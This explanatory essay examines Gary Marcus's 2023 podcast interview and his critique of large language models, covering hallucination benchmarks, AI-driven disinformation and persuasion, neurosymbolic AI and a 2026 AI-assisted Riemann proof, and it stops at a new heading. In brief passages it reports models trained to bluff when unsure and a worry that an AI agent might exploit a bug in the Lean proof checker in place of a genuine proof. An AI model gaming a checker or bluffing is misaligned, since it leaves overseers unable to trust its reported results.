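# "Will Humanity Survive AI?": Gary Marcus on Yascha Mounk's podcast The Good Fight, May 2023

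## The interview and the moment it appeared

*Will Humanity Survive AI?* (2023) is an episode of the podcast The Good Fight in which the political scientist Yascha Mounk interviews the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about artificial intelligence. It came out on 20 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The episode runs 60 minutes and 11 seconds on Mounk's own page and 63 minutes on podcast apps, probably because the app version includes advertisements.

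According to the producers' show notes, Marcus and Mounk discussed the shortcomings of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), why Marcus felt the industry was on the wrong path to superintelligent AI, and why he "nonetheless" believed that the eventual emergence of superior AI might pose a serious threat to humanity. This account of his case draws on those notes and on his other statements from the period, which he may not have repeated to Mounk.

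The "nonetheless" is there because in 2023 people who thought chatbots overrated often thought talk of human extinction overblown as well, and people who feared extinction often did so because they expected chatbots to keep getting better. Marcus doubted the chatbots and still worried about what might come after them. These views are consistent. Whether language models lead to superintelligence is a question about one engineering method, while the danger of superintelligence depends on what happens if anyone builds it, by any method. If he were right about the danger but wrong about the method, the threat would arrive sooner than he expected, and from systems he considered unreliable.

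### The host and the guest

Mounk came to the subject as a generalist. He teaches international affairs at Johns Hopkins University and has written mostly about the troubles of liberal democracy, in books such as *The People vs. Democracy* (2018) and *The Great Experiment* (2022). In July 2020 he founded Persuasion, a philosophically liberal, non-profit online magazine that also produces The Good Fight. Marcus was therefore addressing people who follow politics and ideas, few of whom would have known the technical literature. Mounk later interviewed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for The Good Fight's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in December 2026 he told his guest in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* that he had been thinking and writing a lot about AI.

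Marcus's doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under the psychologist Steven Pinker, dealt with how children form words, and his early research concentrated on mistakes such as "breaked" and "goed". A child who says "goed" has probably not copied it from an adult. The obvious explanation is that the child has learned a rule (add "-ed" for the past) and applies it too widely. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether the mind contains such rules, because some had built neural networks that produced past tenses without any explicit rule. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections.

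An experiment with babies shows what Marcus thought such networks were missing. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999), he and three colleagues played infants two minutes of nonsense syllables in a fixed pattern, such as ABA ("ga ti ga"). They then played new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). The infants paid attention for longer when the pattern changed. They could not have been relying on which syllables tend to follow which, because every syllable in the test was new. Marcus concluded that they had extracted something like an algebraic rule, in which A and B are variables that can stand for any sound. He argued that the usual networks of the day, which learned what tends to follow what, would fail to carry the pattern over to new sounds. Other researchers disagreed, and some presented networks that they said could do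 it.

His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* extended this into a general claim that explaining the mind requires both networks and symbols, meaning explicit operations on variables. His later criticism of AI makes recognisably the same argument about machines instead of infants.

He has also worked in the industry he criticises. In the mid-2010s he co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in December 2016. He directed Uber's AI efforts for a few months and left in March 2017. Two years later he started Robust.AI, a robotics software company, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. By 2023 he was an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and hosted the podcast "Humans vs Machines with Gary Marcus".

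The biography in GBH's *Gary Marcus* credits him with "anticipating many of the current limitations decades in advance". Speaker biographies flatter, so what he published, and when, is better evidence. In *The New Yorker* in 2012 he wrote about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, which was then beginning its rise. He called it "a better ladder" but added that a better ladder "doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". He was still quoting the line in slides for a talk in late May 2023, with the moon now labelled AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI about as capable as a person across all kinds of mental work. Marcus concedes real progress with this comparison, but his claim is hard to test because any further progress is compatible with never reaching AGI, and he didn't say how much would change his mind.

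A decade after the ladder remark, Marcus was saying much the same thing more bluntly. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (November 2021), he discussed the need for more open scientific debate in the field and what AI researchers could learn from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. He then published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Justin Hendrix interviewed him about it the following month in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* and quoted its conclusion: "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own". Marcus had therefore settled on this view well before ChatGPT existed. A listener could take that as foresight, or could wonder how much he had let the new systems count as evidence.

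### Language models, hallucinations and superintelligence

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of, say, 0.9 and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

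The probability of a complete passage is the product of these single steps:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token, and the upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to increase this product for text that people wrote. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. To make a chatbot, a company then trains the model further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its replies.

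Marcus and the companies agreed that the models work by prediction. In his written testimony to the Senate in May 2023, excerpted in beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I.*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "large-scale statistical prediction machines", similar to a phone's auto-complete function but much larger and more complex. They disagreed about what prediction amounts to at a large enough scale. Altman added that a model learns from data about the world and predicts better as a result, while Marcus had described the models in 2020 as approximating "language use rather than language understanding". Describing the mechanism does not settle which of them is right, because understanding a proof or a detective story would help a great deal in predicting its next line well.

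A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot asked for sources may cite an article that nobody wrote, with a plausible author, journal and year. The word is a little misleading, since the model is not seeing things, and it does not imply intent to deceive. Hallucinations are troublesome because a false answer can be as fluent and confident as a true one, which gives the reader no warning. Marcus told the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, that large language models are "special in their unreliability". These models are one kind of generative AI, which also includes programs that make images, sound and video.

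Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every human player does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Superintelligence is also well beyond AGI. This difference matters for reading Marcus, who often argued about AGI in these months, while the show notes refer to "superintelligent" and "superior" AI. If language models cannot reach AGI, then presumably they cannot reach superintelligence by themselves either, but they could reach AGI without reaching superintelligence.

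### From ChatGPT to the Senate

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history. Language models had existed for years, but now anyone with a browser could talk to one and see it make things up.

In his slides of May 2023, Marcus gave his own account of how the mood had changed. He said that in the first half of 2022 AGI seemed imminent to many people, and "Scale is all you need" became a slogan. (Scaling means improving models by using more data, computing power and larger networks.) By May 2022 ridicule of the sceptics had become a meme. He described a "plot twist" around the end of that year. Companies scaled back their promises about driverless cars, and one of them, Argo, closed. People began to worry publicly about language models, and some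 of his critics changed their position.

This sceptic's history leaves out how much people liked ChatGPT. David Marchese's interview with Marcus for *The New York Times Magazine* in the spring of 2023, *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?*, opens with more balance, describing a wave of "excitement, fear, curiosity and debate" that kept growing as rival companies hurried out their own systems. Enthusiasm and alarm rose together, and both increased demand for Marcus. By the end of 2022 he was already making frequent broadcast appearances, including on NPR, CNN, the BBC and *60 Minutes*, and Mounk's interview was part of that run.

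In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, until developers had proper safeguards. Marcus signed it, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

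The letter's signatories wanted a pause for different reasons. Some feared that the next few models might slip out of human control. Marcus's main reason, which he gave in his newsletter on 28 March under the title "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", was the short-term danger of "mediocre AI that is unreliable" but used everywhere. He kept to this concern in his April TED talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), where he asked whether truth and reason would survive the spread of untrustworthy systems and called for a global non-profit organisation to regulate them.

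On Tuesday 16 May, Marcus testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a ChatGPT-generated statement in a cloned voice to demonstrate the risks of identity theft and deceptive impersonation (Bradley, *U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Historic Hearing on AI Regulation*, 2023). The statement began, "Too often we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The demonstration used tools that were already available and did not require superintelligence.

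The three witnesses who testified before the senators were Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Marcus. Marcus was the only one who did not represent a company that sells AI, and he pressed for outside oversight of the technology. He was not entirely an outsider, though. Bloomberg's *AI Leader Sees a Rare Chance in Congress for Wins on Regulation* (2023), published the next day, introduced him as a robotics-industry executive as well as a leading figure in AI research. In that article, he praised the senators for working across party lines and moving faster than Congress had on social media.

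PBS News Hour's *OpenAI CEO tells lawmakers AI regulation is needed* (2023), for which William Brangham interviewed Marcus on the day of the hearing, reported that some speakers had compared AI to the industrial revolution and others to the atomic bomb. "Will Humanity Survive AI?" was a fairly ordinary podcast title that week. Mounk published the episode on Saturday, four days after the hearing. The show notes don't give a recording date, so he and Marcus may well have talked before Marcus went to Washington.

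## Why language models produce falsehoods, and how people can exploit that

Marcus attributes hallucination to next-word prediction itself. He told Bremmer in the GZERO Media interview that a model analyses how words relate to each other but has no grasp of how ideas or things in the world relate. He called the result "auto complete on steroids".

ChatGPT invented a pet chicken named Henrietta for Marcus. Nobody recorded the probabilities behind that sentence, but on Marcus's account the process would go roughly like this. The model was trained on a great many short biographies. When a user asks about Marcus, it begins with details people have often written about him, such as his professorship and his books, and it gets these right because the common continuation is also the true one. Biographies often end by mentioning a family or a pet. Hardly anyone has written about Marcus's pets, but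 the model still has to pick a next token, and some tokens are always more probable than others. After "chicken", a name is likely to follow, and Henrietta is a good name for a hen. Each step is plausible given the words before it, but the model never looks up whether Marcus keeps chickens, because it has no separate list of facts to look in.

If this is right, errors should be most common on topics people have written little about. Marcus described that pattern in *This is the teenage phase of AI* (2023), an interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. He said a chatbot's biography of a scientist is mostly correct until the user asks for more detail, and then the chatbot makes up studies.

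A more harmful falsehood concerned the law professor Jonathan Turley. In the spring of 2023 a colleague asked ChatGPT which law professors had been accused of sexual harassment, and its answer included Turley. It described a trip to Alaska with Georgetown University students in 2018 and cited an article in *The Washington Post*. Turley had never taught at Georgetown or made such a trip, and the *Post* had never published the article. Marcus suggested to Calcalist that the story might have come from the word "sexual" appearing somewhere near Turley's name, because Turley had talked to the *Post* in 2018 about a former student, Michael Avenatti, who was then the lawyer of the porn star Stormy Daniels. This is a guess, though it fits the way language models produce falsehoods.

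Bremmer asked why a chatbot couldn't run a quick search and delete whatever turned out to be false. Marcus replied that the program would have to turn its sentences into logical statements and compare them with a database, which researchers had been trying to do for 75 years. He said an ordinary Google search works because a person sorts through the results. Turley's case supports Marcus. Microsoft's Bing, which combined GPT-4 with web search, repeated the accusation and cited the newspaper column in which Turley had denied it as one of its sources.

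Marcus then called these systems "illiterate", a description that now seems wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in web browsing and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It is hard to see how a system could do this without some understanding of the questions. But a model that reads well can still make things up, so how often it does so has to be measured separately.

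### The prediction about GPT-5 and GPT-6

In September 2023, a few months after the Mounk episode, GZERO Media's *Can we trust AI to tell the truth?* quoted Marcus's forecast that GPT-5 would keep hallucinating "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and that the same was true of GPT-6. In the full interview, he allowed for an exception if a new model involved "some radical new machinery".

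Both models still produce falsehoods, so the forecast came true as worded. But it was an easy forecast to get right, since a single invented citation would satisfy it. Bremmer saw the problem and asked whether the later models would hallucinate to the same degree. Marcus called GPT-4's improvement marginal and gave no figure for its successors.

The condition makes the forecast harder to score. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training (the next-word stage), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). GPT-6 falls somewhere between Marcus's two cases. It is more than a bigger version trained on more data, but reinforcement learning was already used in the first ChatGPT and hardly counts as radical new machinery. Marcus wasn't risking much, because if GPT-6 had stopped hallucinating, he could have credited the additional methods.

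### How often models guess

A better test of his explanation is how much the problem varies from one language model to another. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out a way to measure this for Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models. They assembled 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, difficult enough that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of a type of coke in million Btu per short ton (it is 24.8). The model gets no web search, and its instructions are to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

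incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and measures how often it answered those wrongly instead of declining to answer. A rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of what the model says is false.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the same figure at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two Google models did far better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

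Suppose that each model faces 100 questions and gets 60 right, a number invented to keep the comparison simple. It can either guess or decline to answer the other 40.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions, if 60 are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 2 |

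Leaving partly correct answers aside, a user of the first model would receive 84 answers, 24 of them false, while a user of the last would receive 62, 2 of them false.

The models don't all know the same amount, and the firm's other scores show roughly how much they differ. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon leads with 54, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus got about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong, while Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Opus knew more but also guessed much more. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so with a hallucination rate of 4% it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It avoids errors by often declining to answer, which might suit a doctor checking a dose but not someone looking for ideas.

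The claim that the fault is inherent still holds in one form, since no model on the list has a rate of zero and a system that produces likely text can always produce a likely falsehood. But Marcus's answer to Bremmer suggested something stronger, that the problem would not get much better without a different kind of machine. The spread from 4% to 59% among large language models counts heavily against that. So does Google's improvement, since its Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original test in late 2025, less than a year before Argon. A defender of Marcus could reply that Google may have added something to Argon that it has not disclosed, but he would then have to say what it was.

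Training incentives explain the spread better. Jackson and colleagues take up an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most tests of AI reward guessing. On an ordinary test, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right can therefore expect p points from a guess and none from holding back, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, the expected gain from guessing becomes

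p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above one half. Developers who train their models to do well on the first kind of test will get models that bluff, much as a school that never marked down wrong answers would get pupils who never left a blank.

A model can hold back at the right moments only if something in it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. On Marcus's account, models could hardly do this. He told Calcalist that GPT systems "don't have the internal architecture to track a set of facts". They do lack a separate database, but the best score for correct answers on the current test is 68%, which Claude Fable 5.1 achieved without looking anything up. The facts must be somewhere in the parameters, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Marcus preferred systems that reason from explicit facts, and the case for combining them with neural networks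 doesn't depend on denying that the networks store facts too.

He was right, though, that greater capability would not solve the problem by itself. Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, although it tied for the most correct answers. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 led the general rankings but still had a hallucination problem, The Decoder (2026) reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed, reached 92%. GPT-6 Astra then lowered the rate to 51% while answering slightly more questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but that figure is not strictly comparable with the 51% because the firm had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy.

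Hallucination rates also depend on what is measured. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed the figure to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for the same model. The two companies clearly measured different things, and the Artificial Analysis test is deliberately harsh because the questions are hard, search is turned off, and the rate excludes every correct answer. The test is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an everyday answer will be wrong.

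### Falsehood on purpose

Henrietta and the Turley story were misinformation that nobody intended. Marcus worried more about disinformation, which people spread on purpose. He had already linked the two in the Bremmer interview, when he cited a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, as evidence that GPT-4 was no more truthful than its predecessor. NewsGuard had found that GPT-4 produced known false narratives more often than GPT-3.5. But a model that writes a false story on request is doing what the user asked, and has not necessarily made a mistake about the facts. Eliminating hallucination would therefore not stop people from using models to produce disinformation, and a more capable model may write better propaganda.

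Marcus's argument was mainly about cost. He told Calcalist that Russia paid people about $1 million a month to produce disinformation during the 2016 US presidential election, and that its budget limited how much they could write. With a language model, he argued, the cost falls to "almost nothing", the quality rises, and the people writing it no longer need good English. They can produce endless variations of the same lie, citing studies that never took place. Asked why this was worse than the lying people had always done, he answered that people could also kill each other before guns existed, but cheaper and better weapons made the problem much bigger.

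Marcus attached a conspiracy story written by GPT-4 to his Senate testimony. The demonstration was effective because any senator could see that GPT-4 produced fluent, confident nonsense on demand. It showed that such material was now cheap to produce, but not that anyone would come across the story or believe it.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made this point a few months later in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), arguing that the internet already held far more falsehood than anyone could read and that most people saw little of it. The heaviest consumers were a small group who went looking for it, often because it suited what they already believed. If demand limits how much misinformation people read, a tenfold increase in supply will mostly go unread. A propagandist with a million new articles also still needs an audience, and followers and trusted outlets are harder to get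 than text.

The 2024 elections gave this view some support. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-generated political content from that year's elections around the world. (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video.) They found no intent to deceive in half the cases; some politicians, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. They estimated that making content similar to the deceptive cases without AI would often have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

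This is good evidence against the prediction that falsehoods would immediately overwhelm elections, but weaker evidence against Marcus's full argument. Journalists had noticed all of these cases, and fake audio and images are easier to notice than a thousand ordinary-looking comments. Marcus was also worried about harm beyond changed votes. He told Calcalist that people surrounded by plausible lies would "simply despair" or believe whatever they liked, until nobody trusted anything. Counting deepfakes wouldn't measure that damage, though Marcus offered no way to measure it either.

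Conversations may persuade people differently from mass-produced articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. This is close to what Marcus feared, since a system that can produce a plausible claim for any purpose is evidently well suited to persuasion.

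*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of experiment with candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually find for television advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points. These are large shifts for politics, but the researchers had recruited people who agreed to talk with the chatbot. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a chatbot can get voters' attention, which Simon, Altay and Mercier thought was the hard part.

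A popular chatbot already has an audience. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in three months, as Marcus noted in his interview with Calcalist. Its users come looking for answers, so weak demand and poor distribution offer little protection against false ones, even if no propagandist is involved.

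## Whether language models are the wrong path to superintelligence

A language model might stop inventing facts and still be a long way from general intelligence. Marcus expected as much, and his reasons go back to his work on infants. As premises and a conclusion, his argument is roughly:

1. General intelligence requires abstract reasoning, a stable store of facts and a model of how the world works.
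2. A network trained to predict text does not acquire these, however much data and computing power its developers add.
3. Scaling language models will therefore not produce general intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

This is the reasoning behind the analogy of a better ladder that still doesn't reach the moon. Marcus's May 2023 slides, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, listed what he thought current systems lacked: abstraction, reasoning, factuality and compositionality, which means understanding a whole from its parts and how they fit together. A system with compositionality can distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Nearly everyone would agree that general intelligence needs these things, but people disagree about whether prediction can produce them.

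Marcus's oldest evidence that it can't is an experiment from 1998, which he described to Leah Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*. He trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The training examples were all even numbers written in binary, so they ended in 0. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Given 1011, a network would tend to answer 1010. Because the correct final digit had always been 0 in training, the connections leading to that digit had been set to produce 0 whatever the input. A person shown the same examples would probably think "just copy it", although the examples fit the network's rule equally well.

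In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a 2026 conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, Marcus compared a network's training examples to a cloud of points. He said that a network does reasonably well inside the cloud and starts to break down outside it, and that this was still true of current models. On this view, more data makes the cloud bigger but doesn't change how the network performs outside it.

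An altered riddle shows the kind of failure Marcus had in mind. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a doctor can't operate on the injured boy "because he's my son"; the doctor is the boy's mother. The statistician Colin Fraser changed the story so that the mother was dead, but ChatGPT still answered that the doctor was the mother. Marcus recounted the example in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024).

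A large enough training set may be sufficient, though. If a model is trained on a large share of everything people have written, few questions will be unlike anything in its training, and a long chain of familiar steps can lead to a new result. In an essay for Fortune (2025), Marcus recalled how Altman and others had mocked his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, and cited remarks by the investor Marc Andreessen in November 2024 as an early sign that pure scaling was reaching its limits. By then companies were adding other things to their models, and Marcus had long held a view about what they should add.

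### Neural networks with rules

Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network with a symbolic system, which is software that applies explicit rules to explicit statements. Marcus compares the two parts to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The network makes quick guesses from familiar examples, and the symbolic system works through the logic. Similarly, a child who has memorised the times table up to 12 × 12 needs a separate procedure to work out 13 × 14.

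With Doug Lenat, who created the common-sense database Cyc, Marcus considered five ways of combining language models with symbolic systems. In one, the symbolic system checks the language model's output. In another, it supplies correct statements that steer the model towards the truth. Marcus saw both ideas in AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, the Google DeepMind systems that together reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. He was delighted but noted that people had first translated the problems into formal mathematics by hand. He thought hybrids were necessary for AGI but wouldn't be enough by themselves.

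The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, was very sceptical. Training improves a network through small adjustments, but a logical rule either applies or doesn't, so there are no slight improvements to guide the training. AlphaProof avoids this problem by keeping the rules outside the network. The network proposes proof steps, a separate program accepts or rejects them, and the result can be used as a reward in training.

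### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The same arrangement has since produced a much bigger result. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. The positions of these zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

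The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against fixed rules. To take a much smaller example, suppose someone asks a model to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The model writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and proposes that their sum is 2mn. Lean rejects the step because the rules of algebra don't allow it. The model then tries 2(m + n), which Lean accepts, so the finished proof doesn't include the mistake.

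Checking each step with Lean helps more as proofs get longer. If each step has probability p of being right, an unchecked proof of n steps is sound with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.00004. With a checker, the model can retry each failed step until it passes, which takes an average of 1/p attempts per step, or about 1.01. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can always find a correct step eventually. It also leaves out the hardest part, finding steps that help prove the theorem, because Lean can confirm only that a step is valid.

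The checker has to be reliable too. Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, and Breitner responded by building a formally verified checker. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the kernel had accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof and that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had also confirmed that it proved the right statement, since a checker would accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem.

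One reading is that the result shows how far language models can go. Lean had existed for years without anyone using it to prove the hypothesis, and it doesn't come up with strategies. Alpöge and Claude did that, and Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". As recently as August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis but had found a lesser new result while trying. Claude had no published proof to memorise, and if the problem was outside the cloud of points, the model did not break down there.

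In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that an exceptional mathematician had guided the model's work for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He added that he had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, which was a specific and good forecast.

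He then compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which he described as brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used the same comparison to make the opposite point. When OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" and asked for a serious discussion of where mathematics should go next, Scientific American reported.

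But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for programming and office work. The complaint about brute force was also soon out of date. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). But on 25 November a 76,000-line Lean version appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Michael Rubinstein's checks in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) confirmed that version as well.

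Marcus is right that a hybrid produced the proof, and he can fairly claim that the companies needed more than scale. But Lean was a ready-made tool, and the new part was a much stronger language model. This makes language models look like an incomplete path rather than a wrong one. In 2024 Marcus said that the choice was to abandon them or to use them as components of larger systems, and the companies have done the latter.

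Marcus's use of the word "symbolic" has become very broad. He told Greene that most recent progress came from the harness, the ordinary software around a model, and that this was "really symbolic AI" because it included loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. By that standard, almost any product that uses a language model is neurosymbolic, which would make the claim that AGI requires neurosymbolic AI very hard to refute.

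### Unfamiliar games and open-ended work

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the abilities Marcus thought were missing. Each task is an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the player must work out the rules by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". The gap of almost 30 points supports Marcus's view that the software around a model matters. Even so, the standard score had risen from under 1% to about 70% in eight months.

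ARC Prize had found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on each game, such as the current level, the lengths of mechanisms and which control did what. ARC Prize called these notes a symbolic world model. Marcus, who had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, often to hostility, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). But OpenAI has not disclosed any separate symbolic engine inside Astra. If a trained network wrote the notes, as seems likely, Marcus was right that intelligence needs symbols but wrong that training wouldn't produce them.

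Engineers can also build the symbolic part by hand. Case and Danger did so for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, which has no neural network, scored 13.33% on the public tasks at $0.000035 per task. When they combined it with the previous year's best neural entry, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. This is good evidence that hybrids can help small, cheap systems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, though on different tasks and with far more computing power.

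Marcus's remaining doubt is about robustness. He expected GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and believed that no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. He also described to Hoffmann his test from 2014, in which an AI should be able to watch a new film and explain why the characters acted as they did, or why a line is funny, as reliably as an ordinary viewer.

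Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share some of this doubt. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

This fits Marcus's forecast about verifiable fields, but the cause may differ from the one he proposed. A company can train a model on millions of problems that a program can grade. No program can grade a business strategy or a research paper nearly as well, so the model has less to learn from. If that is the obstacle, better ways of judging open-ended work would help, and the networks themselves might not have to change. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

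For superintelligence, the chasm matters most in AI research. A computer can test the mathematics and code that make up much of that research, but not the choice of what to investigate. If language models can do enough of the work to speed up the search for their successors, they could lead to superintelligence even if its design is different. Marcus's argument doesn't rule this out. Williams thought the Riemann proof might be an early sign of faster progress of this kind, but added that nobody knows.

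### Mounk on the "AI denialists"

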